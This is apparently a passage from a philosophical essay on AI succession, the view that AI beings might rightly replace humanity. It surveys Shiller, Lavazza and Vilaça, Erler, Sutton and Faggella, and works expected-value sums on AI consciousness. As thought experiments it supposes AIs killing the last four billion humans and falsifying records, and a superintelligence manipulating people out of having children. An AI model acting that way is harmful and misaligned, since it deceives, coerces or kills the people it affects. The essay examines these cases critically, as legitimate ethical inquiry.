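The first premise sounds obvious because we usually take "future generations" to mean our descendants. People save for their grandchildren and protect rivers for whoever will live beside them. Asking whether the phrase also covers artificial creatures is much like asking whether "humanity" does, and deciding that it does can't by itself give us a reason to make room for them. Shiller could avoid the phrase and say that we have a strong reason to make the future as good as possible, whoever lives in it. That position is consistent, but protecting a river for the sake of one's grandchildren doesn't commit someone to it.

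The harm to the last human generations also seems significant. If Scheffler was right about how people would react to a world without children, they might lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. Many people also want grandchildren more than anything money can buy. A defender of succession might propose spreading the change over many centuries to reduce the shock, but there would still be a last generation.

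In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly by providing a collective afterlife, a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. This reason depends on the beings' relation to us. We must have made them, and they must be enough like us to carry on something of ours, so it isn't enough that someone, somewhere, is flourishing. The argument doesn't require them to replace us, since people can have both artificial offspring and children.

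### Insurance against extinction

A more cautious proposal treats AI successors as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have intrinsic value as conscious and rational beings, and that we should try to save humanity. But if irreversible climate change or an incurable virus were about to make our survival impossible, they think we should try to pass on as much of that value as we can to humanoid robots.

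Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother who fears that her sick daughter will die hopes that a robot, Klara, can learn to take the girl's place. In their proposal, a robot would receive a large store of someone's memories as stories, pictures and sounds, and would learn that person's character from a record of their behaviour. They don't expect engineers to copy brains. All the robots would also share some traits, such as an aversion to harming others. A machine-learning system would help to choose these traits, because people would never agree on a list.

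These robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of the value of the human world. The robots could behave well towards one another, even without moral motives as we understand them. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until conscious beings lived on Earth again.

Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that the money might be better spent on preventing extinction. He also questioned whether the plan would help against a rogue superintelligence, since friendly AIs strong enough to stop it from destroying our successors should be strong enough to stop it from destroying us. But he granted that making no plans for the worst case could be irresponsible.

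His main doubt is about successors without experiences. He allows that, on some theories, we could survive as such beings. If we can define mental states by what they do, a machine that felt nothing might be psychologically continuous with a person. Some philosophers also think that knowledge, achievement and friendship are good for us apart from how they feel. On these views, a person might survive human extinction as an unconscious robot and continue to have these goods.

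Erler asks who would want this. Suppose a doctor offered you many extra years in which you would be as unaware as a sleepwalker, but would play the piano superbly and finish your novel. Nobody, including you, would ever hear the music or consciously read the book. Erler expects few people to accept. The thought experiment is persuasive, but it tests only whether we want such a life for ourselves. An unconscious world might still have some other kind of value, though it would be hard to say what that value was, or for whom. Erler concludes that the plan makes much more sense if engineers can build conscious successors. If the same individuals also survived in the new form, he would call the extinction "benign".

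Another commentator, Walter Glannon, asked whether value could emerge from successors at all and whether they would be categorically different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça replied that unconscious successors would be witnesses to what human beings had done and might build conscious life in the future. They also cited a study in which ChatGPT-4's responses to games and personality tests closely resembled those of human participants. This is weak evidence that successors would be like us in the relevant respect, because the tests measured behaviour and Erler's doubt is about experience. The possibility that unconscious machines would restart conscious life is a better answer, but it makes them valuable only as a means, and only to the extent that they are likely to succeed.

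### A sum with a tipping point

Suppose a human future would be worth 100 units, while an AI future would be worth 300 if its members were conscious and nothing if they weren't. Let *p* be the probability that they would be conscious. The expected value of the AI future is 300*p*, which is greater than 100 if *p* is more than one third.

The tipping point moves when we change the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | The AI future has the higher score when |
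|---|---|
| None | *p* is above 1/3 |
| The human future has only a 30 per cent chance of happening, and is worth nothing otherwise | *p* is above 1/10 |
| We give AI lives half as much weight, because they are less closely connected to us | *p* is above 2/3 |
| *p* is 1/2, but conscious AIs might be miserable, which would be worth −300 | The chance that conscious AIs live well is above 5/6 |

The sum doesn't depend on whether the AIs are humanity. The third change gives weight to their relation to us, but we can judge that relation by known links such as descent and shared memory.

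Nobody knows the value of *p*. Estimates for existing language models depend heavily on the probability researchers start from, and future AIs may be very different. This uncertainty is a reason to wait. Suppose *p* is exactly one third, so the two futures have equal expected value, and researchers could find out whether the AIs would be conscious before anyone made an irreversible choice. There would be a one-in-three chance that we would choose the AI future and get 300, and otherwise we would keep the human future and get 100. The expected value is about 167, compared with 100 if we chose today. Waiting is worth less if it is dangerous or if no research could ever settle the matter.

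We can also use the numbers to check Erler's worry about insurance. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of dying out and *p* is 10 per cent, so successors would be worth 30. Without successors, the expected value of the future is 90. With successors ready to take over if we die out, it is 93. But if preparing them took money from prevention and raised the chance of extinction to 15 per cent, the expected value would be 89.5, which is lower than if we had not prepared successors at all.

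Adding up the value of an outcome can expose a bad plan, but the total leaves out whether anyone agreed to the change and who suffered for it. It also measures happiness, knowledge and loyalty on a single scale. Adams would say that we can't judge a future well without knowing how it would come about.

### Two ways to reach stage 5

Two imagined histories end with exactly the same eight billion AIs. In the first, humanity declines peacefully, as in the original five-stage case. In the second, a group of AIs kills all four billion humans alive at stage 3, builds replacements for them and falsifies the records. In both histories, the AIs at stage 5 have the same languages, music and beliefs about the past, and they are equally happy.

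Someone who knew either history in full could still leave open whether the AIs at the end were humanity. But in the second history four billion people died by violence, however we describe the AIs. Suppose one of the killers says in his defence that humanity didn't end, because it lives on in the AIs. Even if we accept that use of the word, he killed people who wanted to live. If he says instead that the end of humanity is only a matter of description, he has changed the subject, because whether he killed those people is a matter of fact.

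If we count only the value of outcomes, killing the remaining humans may turn out better than letting their population decline. Suppose, in line with the figures above, that a year of an AI's life is worth three units and a year of a human life is worth one. If the human population would otherwise have fallen steadily from four billion at stage 3 to nothing at stage 5, people would have lived about 400 billion more years in total. Giving those years to AIs instead would add two units per year, or 800 billion. If each victim's terror and pain subtracted 50 units, four billion deaths would subtract 200 billion, and the killing would still produce 600 billion more units than the gradual decline.

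A utilitarian can reply that beings prepared to commit such a crime would be unlikely to build a happy world, and that a rule allowing it would leave everyone afraid. Both points are sensible, but they make the killing wrong only because of its side effects. Most people think the killers wronged each of their victims, however well things turned out later. The separateness of persons explains why, since the happiness of the AIs at stage 5 does not compensate anyone who died at stage 3.

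How a population changed can affect how we judge the result, even when nobody kills anyone. Adams shows this with two imaginary worlds that Parfit compared in *Reasons and Persons*. In the first, two equally large populations live on separate continents and don't know of each other. One has extremely good lives, which we can score at 100, and the other has lives half as good, at 50. The second world has a single population, as large as both together, whose lives score 80, above the first world's average of 75. Adams asks how the first world could turn into the second. If the populations never met, one must have died out while the other grew. Adams finds it hard to see that disappearance as a good thing, even if it happened because everybody in that population freely chose celibacy. He would find the same result much more attractive if the richer population had discovered the poorer one and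 made sacrifices to help it. He concludes that we judge changes more confidently than we judge states of the world apart from their history.

Even without violence, the first history could involve wrongdoing. Torres imagines a superintelligence so persuasive that it talks everyone out of having children. If it gave people good arguments and left them free to disagree, someone with an equivalence view would have no complaint. But it might instead exploit each person's loneliness and fear, or make raising a child so expensive that few could afford it. Nobody would die early, but manipulation or pressure would have kept many people from having the families they wanted.

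### Welcoming AI successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, was one of several prominent advocates of AI succession in 2025. That September he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He argued that no single authority controls what humanity does, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that we should be glad. Sutton said that it seemed to be our choice whether to take pride in such beings as our offspring or to be horrified because they are not us. We can choose what to call them, but whether pride would be reasonable depends on how the AIs live and what they did to become our successors.

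The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium called Worthy Successor in San Francisco in June 2025. According to *Wired*, he wants developers to aim for an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it determine the future of life. He requires it to be conscious and able to create new kinds of experience. Requiring consciousness rules out the unconscious world whose value Erler doubted, but a being could meet both conditions and have no attachment to anything humans had made.

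Panickssery in 2025 and Hendrycks in 2026 objected to the idea because of how the successors would be related to us. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, instead asked why the idea appeals to people in an October 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argued that people who build or admire a technology that might end humanity are in an uncomfortable position, and believing that the ending would be good makes them feel better. This may well explain why some people hold the view, but a comforting view can still be true, so critics still need to address Shiller's premises.

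Most public argument about AI and extinction does not address this question. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. The evidence comes from a single podcast, and its guests often left their values and definitions unstated, so the researchers had to infer them.

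Definitions and values played a much larger part in the argument over AI companions. One critic accepted that the companions had made people less lonely, but doubted that relief from an artificial partner was the good anyone had set out to measure. Shiller and Panickssery could disagree in the same way about a world of happy AIs, even if they agreed on every forecast of how it would come about.
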